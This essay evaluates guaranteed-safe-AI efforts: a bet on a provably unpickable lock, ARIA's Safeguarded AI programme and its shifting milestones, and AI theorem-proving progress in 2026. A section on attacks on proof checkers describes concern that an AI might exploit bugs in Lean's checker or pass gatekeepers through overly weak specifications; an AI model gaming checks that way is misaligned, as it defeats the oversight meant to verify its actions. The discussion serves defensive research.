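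Neutral outcomes matter much more to Hatfield-Dodds, who would give away $5,000. If Goldhaber wins with probability *w*, the bet ends neutrally with probability *n*, and each man counts a donation as a loss, then Goldhaber's average gain in dollars is 11,000*w* + 500*n* − 1,000, and Hatfield-Dodds's is 1,000 − 11,000*w* − 6,000*n*. Even with no chance of losing outright, Hatfield-Dodds would expect to lose money if the chance of a neutral result were above 1 in 6. Either he thought it very unlikely that anyone would produce the locks, or he did not mind giving to charity.

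### Weeks before the first deadline

By January 2026, Goldhaber had told Hatfield-Dodds that his probability had "fallen below 10%". He had expected at least one relevant project combining physical and computer security to start within the previous six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI assistance alone might advance the work. But the bet breaks even at 9.1 per cent, so by then he would have had little financial reason to take it again.

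Hatfield-Dodds is very likely to win the bet. On 5 December 2026, its first deadline was less than four weeks away. In July, the discussion under *Provably Safe AI* still contained no report of a verified lock and no concession. There might be a design that neither man has mentioned there, but Goldhaber would also need three consistent physical copies by 31 December.

### What counts as picking

Before the two men settled the terms, another commenter advised them to define "pick". The commenter assumed that a device that does no damage but works in a way no lockpicker has thought of should count, but that a robot arm that takes the master key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket should not. Someone else replied that it made little sense to settle the definition before the bet, because finding a good one is a large part of the work the bet is about. On this view, the project's own team should write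 the definition, and the arbiter should judge whether it is adequate. The final terms follow that approach.

A narrow definition of picking makes the proof easier but leaves the lock open to attacks that the proof doesn't cover. A team could prove that none of the tools locksmiths own today can pick the lock, and still lose the bet to someone with a new tool. A very broad definition may make the proof impossible. One commenter imagined an electronic key with pressure sensors and cuts that change depth on command, and asked whether it would count as a pick. Such a device could try every key. If the lock had only the thousand keys that the bet requires, at ten seconds per try the device would open it in under three hours, however well the designers had separated sensing from checking. The designers would therefore need either many more keys or a specification that allows for lucky guesses,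 such as a limit on the chance of opening the lock within an hour.

Omohundro accepted that any formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. For the most critical infrastructure, he wants proofs that hold against any agent that obeys the laws of physics. He also noted that mechanical engineers have good models of the elasticity of steel beams, but an adversary who interferes with their manufacture can make those models false. A proof about a lock would likewise depend on the factory keeping to the design's tolerances and on the metal not wearing beyond them.

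A commenter with experience in provable security for cryptography doubted the wider agenda for similar reasons. Cryptographers had needed decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler than the classes of AI-driven attack Omohundro wanted to rule out. A lock is a simpler problem than those attacks, but the bet allowed little more than two years for all four steps: the definition, the physical model, the proof and the manufacturing.

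### If nobody tried

Hatfield-Dodds's prediction included the possibility that nobody would attempt the lock, and by Goldhaber's account that is roughly what had happened as of his update. Hatfield-Dodds had said he was happy to discuss making bets conditional on a registered attempt, but the final terms contain no such condition. He can therefore win without anyone learning whether a proof about a physical object holds when someone attacks the object.

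By a rough calculation, a win of this kind is only weak evidence about feasibility. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that a serious team would start, whether or not a provably unpickable lock is feasible, and a 50 per cent chance that such a team would succeed if it is. The chance of seeing no lock by the deadline is then 95 per cent if the lock is feasible and 100 per cent if it isn't. Someone who initially thought feasibility was 50 per cent likely should lower that to about 49 per cent after seeing no lock.

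The absence of an attempt is better evidence about what the field chose to do. An advocate had proposed a small project that looked cheap, a leading critic had praised it, and there was a public promise to pay up if it worked. The stakes would hardly have funded the work, since a formal model of the mechanics and three machined locks would probably cost far more than $10,000. Goldhaber and Omohundro had also advised readers to wait for better tools. But by late 2026 AI had written proofs about 123 software libraries, so a shortage of proving power explains the absence less well than it did in 2024. A better explanation is that mechanical engineering has no formal model. Software verifiers can start from an exact definition of a programming language, but a team working on the lock would first have to complete a good part of project 7, which is to build that model.

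### If someone had built it

The most instructive outcome would have been an expert opening a verified lock. Because the design and proof would have been public, both sides could have found out whether the specification had left out a kind of attack, the world model had left out some physics, or the manufacturer had departed from the design. Hatfield-Dodds's general complaint is that safety fails in such gaps, and a picked lock would have been a concrete example. It would not have shown that every such proof fails, since the next team could repair the model and try again.

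A lock that survived would have embarrassed the critics, because it would have shown that people can model a physical object well enough for a proof about it to hold against hostile experts. But a lock has few moving parts and stays where it is put, so success with one would be weak evidence about modelling a biology laboratory, which Hatfield-Dodds had offered in the same thread as a harder exercise. Failed attempts to pick a lock are also limited evidence that a proof made it secure. Joseph Bramah's company displayed a lock with no such proof in its London shop window from 1790, offering 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it, and nobody did until the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs in 1851.

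## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, 2024 to 2026

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million and is the largest effort so far to answer the critics in stages. David Dalrymple, its first director, published the founding thesis in February 2024. He organised it around sceptics' claims and described a demonstration that would refute each one.

### Three claims to refute

Dalrymple wrote that people commonly regard quantitative guarantees for deployed AI as impossible or impracticable. He divided that view into three claims and set up a technical area to challenge each.

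| Technical area | The sceptic's claim | The demonstration that would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Nobody can write a formal definition of real-world safety | A tool with which experts who are not mathematicians can model and specify their own systems, such as power grids or epidemics |
| Machine learning | Even with a specification, it would not pay to train an AI that provably meets it | A learned controller for an important complex system, tested in simulation, that has verified limits on the probability of harm and beats uncertified controllers on both performance and resilience |
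| Applications | Even if such AI existed, the economy would adopt ordinary AI instead | An organisation that keeps such a system in production |

In the tools area, mathematicians would design a language for world models, specifications and proof certificates, and developers would turn it into a software platform. Dalrymple wanted the language to be general enough for AI "copilots" to write descriptions of the world under expert supervision, rather than have people hand-code them as early AI researchers had tried to do. Models from different fields also had to fit together. For instance, a lockdown in an epidemic model changes electricity demand in a model of the grid.

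A single organisation would do the machine learning. It would adapt frontier models to help experts write world models, reason consistently about those models, check whether a proposed action is safe, and train controllers that come with a safe backup. The teams in the applications area would then measure how well the results worked in their own fields.

Dalrymple thought any one of the three demonstrations would make the programme valuable. He wrote that success in all three would reveal "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI".

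### Hard criteria and soft ones

A controller can clearly fail the machine learning criterion. It might have no verified bound, or it might have one but cost more to run than an uncertified controller or perform worse when a power line goes down. The comparison with uncertified controllers is especially useful because it stops a team from meeting the criterion with a system that is safe only because it does almost nothing.

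However, Dalrymple did not name the system or say how low the bound had to be, so a very loose bound would satisfy the wording. The controller would also run only in simulation. That can show whether a certified controller performs well in a model, but not whether the model matches the real world, which is the step Hatfield-Dodds doubts most.

A production deployment is a better test of that step, because the organisation running the system would soon notice if its grid or warehouse behaved differently from the model, and would have its own reasons to switch the system off. Outsiders can also usually find out whether a company is still using a system.

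Other parts of the programme had much softer criteria. Dalrymple planned to judge the theorists largely by how much they built on each other's work, and partly "by subjective review". Users elsewhere in the programme would review the interfaces. A group of theorists could do well on these measures without helping anyone certify a controller. But a rigid target would suit basic mathematics badly, because researchers often discover that they were asking the wrong question. Dalrymple told applicants to treat their initial plans as provisional and to expect that they might change problems every quarter, or even every month.

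The machine learning work, which had the hard criterion, was also the least public. Dalrymple worried that a method for making AI systems obey arbitrary specifications would help people misuse AI as well as help prevent accidents, so he wanted the machine learning organisation to work in a secure facility and keep much of its research private by default. The tools, which had softer criteria, would be open source.

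Within months, Dalrymple revised the thesis and widened the machine learning area to include methods whose estimates are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit. These methods also had to search for worst cases. The 2024 framework paper puts such methods at level 7 on its scale for verifiers, one level below its minimum for strong guarantees. The change made it easier to claim success and harder to show that the programme had failed. But the same revision also moved the first applications work from last to second in the order of funding. People who knew the power grid or the drug supply chain could then tell the theorists early what they needed, which made it less likely that the programme would produce mathematics nobody could use.

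### From trivial problems to transformative ones

Dalrymple listed seven conditions for a good application area. The first is that its problems come in a range of sizes, which he labelled n1 to n5:

- n1 is almost trivial.
- n2 can be solved by analysis, but it is tricky.
- n3 is of practical interest, and existing methods handle it routinely.
- n4 is at the limit of what seems practical today.
- n5 would be a "game-changer" if anyone could make it practical.

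This makes toy domains useful to the programme. A team can debug its method at n1, where everyone knows the right answer, and then find out how far it scales. Many verification methods fail as problems grow. If each battery on a grid can be in one of ten states, three batteries have 1,000 combined states, which a computer can check one by one almost instantly. Twenty batteries have 10²⁰, and checking a billion of them a second would take more than 3,000 years. A proof about three batteries is therefore little evidence that the same method will work for twenty.

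A team can fairly compare its controller with existing methods at the n3 size, because those methods already work there. Such a baseline was another of Dalrymple's conditions. He also asked for areas that scientists already understand in principle, where the difficulty is that "there's just a lot of moving parts", and where automating the largest problems would be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. These conditions rule out human psychology and most of biology. That is sensible for an early demonstration, but it also means the programme would succeed first in the sort of closed domain that critics already concede.

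To turn the ladder into a set of milestones, a team would have to say how many batteries or delivery routes count as n3 and when it expects to reach that number. Dalrymple let applicants choose the sizes and did not say which size the programme had to reach.

Dalrymple did promise a final demonstration. By the end of the programme, AI controllers or decision-support tools would improve on both the performance and the robustness of existing operations in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. His candidates were electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and the allocation of radio channels in 5G networks. Beating existing operations would put the demonstration at about n3 or higher. But he called it a "proof-of-concept", which is weaker than the production deployment he set as the goal of the applications area in the same document.

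### What the demonstration was for

Dalrymple hoped that one certified power grid would change what governments and AI developers believed was possible, so that they might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the most dangerous period had passed. He did not think that the grid itself would make advanced AI safe.

An appendix to the thesis models this as a game. Each of two players either joins the agreement or develops AI in the ordinary way. Joining is costly, because for *T* years a player gets only a fraction *α*₀ of the economic value of unconstrained AI. Dalrymple discounts the future at 5.33 per cent a year. If *γ* = 1/1.0533, and the players get the full value once the *T* years are over, the share of the total that they keep is

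*α* = *α*₀(1 − *γ*ᵀ) + *γ*ᵀ.

Dalrymple assumed that in 2024 people expected the safe path to take about 30 years and to yield about 3 per cent of the value meanwhile. That gives an *α* of 23 per cent, at which neither player wants the agreement. After a successful programme, he thought, people would expect 13 years and 6 per cent. Then *α* is 54 per cent and the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each player's best choice is to cooperate as long as the other does. For intermediate values of *α*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would gain from an agreement but each does better by breaking it.

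Almost all the improvement comes from the shorter wait. If people expected a 13-year wait but still only 3 per cent, *α* would be 52 per cent. So the demonstration mainly had to persuade people that a complete safe path was close, and a controller for one narrow domain is rather indirect evidence of that. The outcome also depends on how likely the players think ordinary AI development is to end in disaster. Dalrymple set a threshold for success at this level (a path shorter than 15 years that yields more than 5 per cent of the value along the way), but he proposed no survey or other way to measure whether the relevant people had come to believe in such a path.

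### Dates at last

The programme first had a timetable in 2025. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that there were nine teams across the UK in the applications area that April. They were to gather requirements and draft models before the tools existed. ARIA was also offering up to five teams a total of £1 million to plan the machine learning organisation, and in June it invited bids for the main award of £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget (ARIA, 2025).

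In that second call, ARIA gave applicants dates for the rest of the programme. In July 2026 ARIA would narrow the applications to two to four areas, and in September 2026 the theorists would deliver a full specification of the modelling and proof languages. By the end of 2027, the teams in the chosen areas would deliver products ready for use or real pilot deployments. These targets are much closer to testable milestones than anything in the 2024 thesis, because an outsider could check in December 2027 whether a pilot was running.

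Applicants also had to propose quantitative metrics for each of the four machine learning jobs, measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did on them, and forecast how the scores would change over two years, taking account of both their own work and general improvements in AI. The forecast was useful because the award would achieve little if ordinary models were going to reach the same scores anyway.

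The winner of the award also had to be a British non-profit with first-class security, so companies and universities could bid only by setting up a separate entity. It needed at least £3.6 million in conditional commitments from other funders. ARIA allowed up to 10 pages for the technical plan and up to 40 for the organisation's governance, finances and security. In 2024 Dalrymple had said he still had to work out, among other things, whether Britain could supply or attract strong enough participants for this part of the programme.

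### No award

Bids closed on 1 October 2025, and ARIA planned to choose a winner by the end of the year. It abandoned the selection, and on 28 November it published an interview in which Dalrymple explained why.

Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, were consistent with this. He now expected many of the abilities the £18 million would have funded to "come online soon by default", which made a dedicated team much less valuable.

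Close to the deadline for bids, Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that it was "more likely than not we'd select zero successful teams". The technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not considered that, but quickly agreed, as did ARIA's chief executive.

Dalrymple's forecast that nobody would win leaves it unclear how good the bids were. A strong team might have been poor value because frontier laboratories were about to do the same work. Or the conditions might have left too few strong teams, as he had feared in 2024. He gives only the first explanation in the interview. It is plausible, but both could easily be true. ARIA could help settle this by publishing the applicants' forecasts of what ordinary AI would achieve without them.

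The timing slightly weakens his explanation. He based it on a trend across four or five models over twelve months, so some of the evidence was already available when ARIA opened the call in June.

The cancellation also left the second sceptical claim, about competitiveness, untested. Better general-purpose AI makes proofs easier to find, which helps a certified controller, but it also improves the uncertified controllers that the certified one has to beat. The general pace of AI progress doesn't show which effect is larger, so finding out requires building the certified controller and comparing it with uncertified ones.

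### Away from the power grid

Early in 2026, ARIA dropped the planned second phase of the applications area, in which teams would have applied certified AI to physical systems such as grids and supply chains. ARIA explained that it had originally aimed to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than giving everyone a general-purpose chatbot. That plan rested on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and ARIA wrote that unexpectedly fast progress had falsified that hypothesis.

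ARIA announced that one of its hypotheses was false, which few research funders do. Its reasoning is sound as far as it goes. ARIA had imagined a secure facility that would contain frontier AI and release only narrower, certified systems made with that AI's help. If people can use powerful and dangerous models directly, the facility protects only those who choose to go through it. However, the hypothesis was not one of the three claims Dalrymple had set out to test. Its failure makes gatekeepers less useful against global risks from AI, but does not affect whether a certified controller could run a power grid better than the current one does, or whether a grid operator would buy it.

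ARIA let the existing application projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few. It singled out a team led by the start-up HASH, which had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

At about this time, Dalrymple became technical advisor and Nora Ammann became director of the programme, the largest test of guaranteed safe AI. Ammann had helped to run the programme since before it began, and had written the best-known defence of the approach.

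### The 2026 thesis

Ammann published a new thesis in May 2026. It has two technical areas, tools and applications, so "Technical Area 2" now means applications instead of machine learning. The £18 million went to the tools, and the programme still ends in 2027.

The platform was originally meant to certify AI controllers of physical systems. Ammann now wants it to serve many AI agents working in parallel on software, hardware and scientific models, with proofs perhaps several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. She compares the most ambitious version to the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which became the basis of most modern databases. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train their models on the open-source tools, since a proof checker is much harder for a model to cheat than a set of software tests.

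Ammann defines success "in the narrow sense" as credible proof points within the programme's lifetime. These are applications that demonstrate AI-assisted formal methods on consequential systems, and the toolkit that makes those applications possible. She expects the most important uses to come from other people after the programme ends. Her definition omits the learned controller and the requirement to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness, which were both in the 2024 criteria. Whether a proof point is "credible" or a system "consequential" is largely a matter of judgement.

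She also plans to keep "regularly recalibrating what counts as the new ambitious frontier", because nobody knows how fast AI will improve. This should help ARIA avoid wasting money on problems that have become easy. But the final target will be whatever looks ambitious in 2027, so outsiders can't compare the outcome with a goal that ARIA set in 2026.

Ammann also writes that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will work instead on making society more resilient. Resilience was already part of the 2024 plan, in which certified systems would eventually defend people against rogue AI, but that plan also included the stag hunt and the agreement to hold back unconstrained AI. The new goal doesn't require rivals to cooperate, because secure software is useful whether or not they hold back, but it would give much less control over the AI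 systems themselves.

### Eight-week tests

ARIA began with cybersecurity. In the November interview, Dalrymple had given two reasons for choosing areas like this one. The first was that if AI was going to change society sooner, the programme had to have an effect sooner, and in information technology people find out quickly whether something works. The second was that he expected AI systems to carry out longer and more complex research on their own, and he wanted a toolkit to help people supervise that work well. His favoured project was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where the internet has replaced many of the dedicated wires that used to connect equipment.

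In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million to test whether formal methods, with AI doing much of the work, can protect important software on a large scale. It planned to pay three to six "Blue Teams" about £3 million each to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties. An independent "Red Team" would attack everything they built.

The work runs in eight-week cycles. A Blue Team declares a specification and a threat model, then spends six weeks building and verifying a component against them. The Red Team can watch throughout. It attacks in the seventh week and reports every attempt, with a reproducible record of any that succeeded. In the eighth week, the Blue Team studies the report and agrees on its next target with ARIA.

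One of ARIA's example targets is the software that manages a private network, deciding which devices may join and which others they can reach. A proof would have to show that only authorised devices can find or connect to a given machine, and that this stays true when someone enrols a new laptop, changes a key or revokes access. It would assume that the encryption works and that whoever issues the identities has not made a mistake. The Red Team's job includes looking for attacks that exploit such assumptions.

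A single cycle is a better milestone than almost anything else in the programme's history. The team says beforehand what it will prove, the deadline is weeks away, and a hostile expert tests whether the proof covers the attacks that matter. This is the same structure as the lock bet, with funding added. ARIA also requires the teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders will be able to rerun the checks, which is a big improvement on the original plan's secret machine learning work.

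The test becomes weaker over several cycles. A team that fails to verify a hard component can choose an easier one for the next cycle, and ARIA judges the project as a whole on a long list of qualities, including the realism of the threat model and the credibility of the path to adoption. ARIA has not set a minimum number or size for the components that must survive attack by the end of November 2027.

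The new domain is also narrower than the old one. ARIA limits its claim to attacks made by sending data to a machine. It excludes attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems or measure a chip's power use, and it estimates that the attacks it covers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. The world model here is mostly a description of how code behaves, which is far easier to get right than a model of a city's demand for electricity. Success would therefore do little to refute the first sceptical claim, that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world.

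### Old and new milestones

The dates in the second column come from the June 2025 call, and the machine learning criterion comes from the 2024 thesis. The third column gives the 2026 plans.

| Part of the programme | Old milestone | New milestone | Status on 5 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platform requirements | May 2026: machine learning organisation signs them off | None published | Nobody could sign, because ARIA never appointed the organisation |
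| Theory | September 2026: full specification of the languages | A reference definition of the languages, with no separate date | No announcement of a finished specification |
| Platform | August or September 2027: finished, with the machine learning organisation taking over maintenance | An open-source toolkit within the programme's lifetime | Not yet due; in May, Ammann was still looking for a way to maintain it after 2027 |
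| Machine learning | 2026–2027: learned controller with verified bounds beats uncertified ones | None | Cancelled in 2025 |
| Choice of applications | July 2026: two to four areas chosen for full products | September 2026: first cybersecurity projects start | Old plan cancelled; eight cybersecurity projects funded |
| Final applications | End of 2027: products ready for use, or real pilot deployments | End of November 2027: verified security components, tested by a Red Team | Not yet due; no results announced |

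The theory work is the only part that reached its old due date without being cancelled. It is meant to produce a single document, about as long as a dissertation, that defines all the languages. In August 2026 ARIA listed 22 theory projects, 15 of them still active. The document was due in September, but that month's version of ARIA's *Funded projects* still described it as something the theorists would produce. They may have handed over a draft privately. On the public record, this looks like a missed date, though a modest one by the standards of research projects.

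ARIA has kept more closely to its plan in cybersecurity. By October, it had funded eight projects, one more than the call's maximum of six Blue Teams and one Red Team. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In September, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised another Blue Team deadline at the end of October, and ARIA was still accepting bids in early December.

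A team that started on schedule on 1 September would have faced its first attack in mid-October, so the first Red Team reports probably exist. ARIA had announced no results from them by 5 December. It is too soon to count this against the programme, but the short cycles will meet the critics' objection only if people outside ARIA can see how the components performed.

### Did the milestones move before anyone could miss them?

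ARIA abandoned the machine learning award about six months before the first delivery date that depended on it, and dropped the second phase of applications before it had to choose the areas. The programme therefore withdrew its hardest tests before they produced a result. Critics who already suspected that guaranteed safe AI was unfalsifiable could cite this as a strong example.

There is still a good case for ARIA. Programmes trying to hide a failure usually report that the problem was harder than they thought, but Dalrymple reported the opposite. He expected other people to solve part of it sooner and without his funding. He was partly right, since within a year of the interview AI had written the proofs about 123 software libraries. A new British non-profit would have spent much of 2026 hiring staff, and by the time it had built a prover, it might well have been behind the models that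 anyone could rent. ARIA also explained its reasons publicly and left the old thesis online, so the two plans are easy to compare.

But those proofs confirm only part of the forecast, that general-purpose AI can do much of the proving. Dalrymple had also wanted the machine learning organisation to help experts write world models of physical systems and to train controllers that could be certified against them. The programme has not yet shown that ordinary frontier models can do this well enough for a grid operator to rely on. If they can, the old demonstration should have become cheaper, and ARIA could have asked one of its nine application teams to attempt it with off-the-shelf models. ARIA instead chose a domain where good world models are much easier to obtain.

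The pace of AI can also be cited as a reason not to proceed whether progress is slow or fast. Slow progress would have been a reason to wait for better tools, as Goldhaber and Omohundro advised in 2024, and fast progress became a reason to cancel. Either reason may be right in a particular case. ARIA could have shown that its decision depended on the evidence by stating in the June call that it would make no award if off-the-shelf models reached a certain score by October. It had asked applicants for the metrics that such a rule would need.

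The cancellation looks like a reasonable use of public money, since ARIA probably got more for its £18 million by putting it into tools. But it also looks like a setback for the case for guaranteed safe AI. The claims that certified AI cannot compete and that nobody would use it are as open as they were in February 2024, and the programme no longer has a dated plan to refute them in the physical world. Ammann has left open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027, but any team funded then would have only months before the programme ends.

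It will be easier to judge whether the new milestones stay fixed. A team that began in September 2026 has time for about seven eight-week cycles, with short breaks between some of them, before the end of November 2027. If ARIA published each declared target alongside the Red Team's report, including any that teams abandoned, readers could see whether the components were getting larger and surviving attack, or whether teams were choosing easier ones.

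## The forecast that AI would write the proofs

*Provably Safe AI* advised people to prepare for better tools because it forecast that AI would soon do much of the work. ARIA's decision to cancel its machine learning award rested on a similar forecast. People who followed the paper's advice would have lost two years if AI had still been poor at writing proofs in late 2026. AI is now good at it, so they can no longer blame weak provers for a lack of results.

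### What waiting gains and costs

In Goldhaber and Omohundro's example of the industrial controller, waiting two years for an AI tool would save the software team almost a year of labour. But a team that started in August 2024 would have finished in August 2025, a year before the tool was due. Waiting was sensible for a team that wanted to save money, but one that wanted to show sceptics that the method works, or find out that it doesn't, would have done better to start in 2024.

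On longer projects, waiting can save both labour and time. Mathematicians have seen this with formalisation, which means rewriting a proof so that a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) says that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which people expected to take years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised the theorem in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher.

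But Claude relied heavily on earlier work. It built on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics with more than 700 contributors, and succeeded only after Anthropic moved the agents to a platform, designed at Columbia University, that tracked which theorems to attempt next. So the case supports preparing at least as much as it supports waiting. Goldhaber and Omohundro had recommended similar preparation for engineering, but mechanical engineering still has no equivalent of Mathlib.

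### Scoring the forecasts

Researchers' forecast of PhD-level theorem proving within about two years came true under almost any definition of the term, though the 2024 post gave none. By 1 August 2026, nine days before the post's second anniversary, OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which solved ten problems on which nobody had advanced the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 in tokens. The model that found them then formalised each argument in Lean.

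Progress had been fast for about a year by then. Harmonic released Aristotle, a system that works with Lean, in October 2025, according to Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented attempts at ten research problems and warned that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The table lists some of the main results and separates new proofs from formalisations of known ones.

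| Date | Mathematics | Did AI find the proof? | Formal version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | Prime number theorem | No | AI wrote it, with human guidance whenever it got stuck |
| March 2026 | Densest sphere packing in 24 dimensions | No | About 500,000 lines, later cut to 200,000 |
| By 1 August 2026 | Ten long-open problems | Yes | A Lean certificate for each |
| 4 September 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem | No | 13 million lines in 11 days |
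| 8 September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem | Yes, in about 88 hours | 17 more hours |
| 20 November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Yes, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge | 17 million lines |
| 30 November 2026 | Four papers on lattice cryptography | Yes | Lean proofs published with the papers |

These are successes, and companies have less reason to publicise failures. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems its model had tried and failed to solve in August. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, measured success on a fixed list of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each AI model had $300 per problem to prove or disprove them in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 per cent. That hardly counts against the forecast, since no human had solved any of them either, but it means someone who needs a proof of a particular hard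 statement can't yet count on getting it.

Goldhaber and Omohundro's "potential positive scenario" did much worse. In it, groups would fine-tune Meta's Llama 4 model in 2025 to write verified software and hardware, the model would spread, and the world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. They presented this as a possibility rather than a prediction, but nothing like it happened in 2025. General-purpose models at OpenAI and Anthropic did the proving instead, and in the summer of 2026 Anthropic was using one of these models to find new weaknesses in cryptography. The proofs about 123 software libraries are a step towards the scenario, but a small one given how much software is in use.

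A commenter on the 2024 post foresaw part of the difficulty. They accepted that AI could do most of the work, but thought the plan would still need at least a five-to-ten-year Manhattan Project, because programmers would have to change their habits and a great deal of infrastructure, much of it physical, would need upgrading. Omohundro replied that programmers only had to realise that verification matters and get AI to do it. He also suspected that the big changes would come only after AI started causing disasters.

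The scenario also had AI removing cryptography's weaknesses to quantum computers. In November 2026, AI found a new quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind several US standards meant to resist such computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, was reassuring about the current standards, because the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even their smallest versions. The group also thought Anthropic's other findings were meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices. So AI had helped both attackers and defenders, and the group advised adopting systems that people can replace quickly.

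Ammann's forecast is harder to score. In January 2025 she expected that AI assistants would soon help experts write formal models of real systems by suggesting edits and producing counterexamples that expose mistakes, but she gave no date. AI now writes formal definitions in bulk, which is a large part of what she expected. But she also wanted people to be able to audit the models, and even in pure mathematics human checking has not kept up.

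### What people still have to read

People no longer need to follow a proof to be confident that it is correct. Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Nobody could have read the proof's 17 million lines in that time. Instead, dozens of people compiled the code, several independent programs checked the proof, and two tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on people being able to trust proofs in this way.

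Translating a claim into Lean is less reliable, because Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives the example of someone writing Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*". Lean accepts this as a statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

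Someone would soon notice that mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If the author had also required *n* to be less than 3, no number would meet both conditions, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. Similarly, if a safety specification is accidentally too weak, the AI proves it easily and the gatekeeper lets the action through.

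In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper had Lean code could easily assume so. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised research, carries a warning that people still need to check whether the formal statements are faithful to the originals.

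Long definitions make this checking much harder. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions, in an AI-written library, determine what the formal theorem means. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions, and he thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that the AI had managed to prove it. That is reasonable for a theorem mathematicians already accept, because leaving a group off the list would make the statement false. It would be poor evidence for a safety specification, where a successful proof may only mean that the specification is too weak.

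Yanahama and Sannai (2026) built a tool that identifies which parts of a Lean project can affect the meaning of its main theorems, so that people can skip the rest. In three projects that consist mostly of proofs, the tool cut the material for review by 94 to 99 per cent. It cut only 27 per cent in a formalisation of XMSS, a digital signature scheme, where most of the work is in the definitions. World models are also mostly definitions, so AI may save people nearly all the work of checking proofs about a power grid but still leave them most of the work of checking the model.

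The Navier–Stokes result also shows that a proof checker cannot detect a gap between a problem as written and the version most experts would have written. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the official prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. Its wording allows for an external force on the fluid. Scientific American reports that most experts leave the force out because they assume it makes no difference. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) uses such a force in its proof, so it solves the official problem but does not cover the version without the force. A safety specification can have the same kind of gap if it includes a term that its writers think is harmless and an AI finds a solution that depends on that term.

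The other problem is with the world model. OpenAI's system proved that the speed of the fluid in the equations can grow without limit in a finite time. Real fluids can't do that, so the equations stop describing the fluid in that situation. People already knew that the equations treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules, but an engineer using a less familiar model might not know where it fails, and could have a valid proof about a flow that cannot exist.

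### When AI attacks the checker

Gatekeepers also depend on a sound proof checker. During 2026, AI became very good at finding bugs, including bugs in the small core program that checks Lean's proofs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people began to worry that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this unless someone had asked it to.

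Breitner responded by writing a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. It was one of the programs that checked the Riemann hypothesis. The volunteers also ran their checks on an exported copy of the proof, which contained no code that could run and tamper with the result. This is encouraging for guaranteed safe AI, because the defenders found a weakness in the earlier checker and had a much stronger one ready within months.

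Checking a proof can still take a lot of computing power. When Buzzard tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A mathematician can wait for a check like that, but a gatekeeper that has to approve a battery command every five minutes would need far shorter certificates.

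### Less time for everything else

AI's success at proving supports one premise of guaranteed safe AI, that machines can supply proofs in quantities that people never could. It doesn't follow that the safeguards will be ready in time. Let *P* be the date when AI can write the necessary proofs, *M* the date when people have specifications and world models they can trust, *A* the number of years it takes to install gatekeepers, and *D* the date when AI without gatekeepers becomes too dangerous to use. The time to spare is

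*D* − max(*P*, *M*) − *A*.

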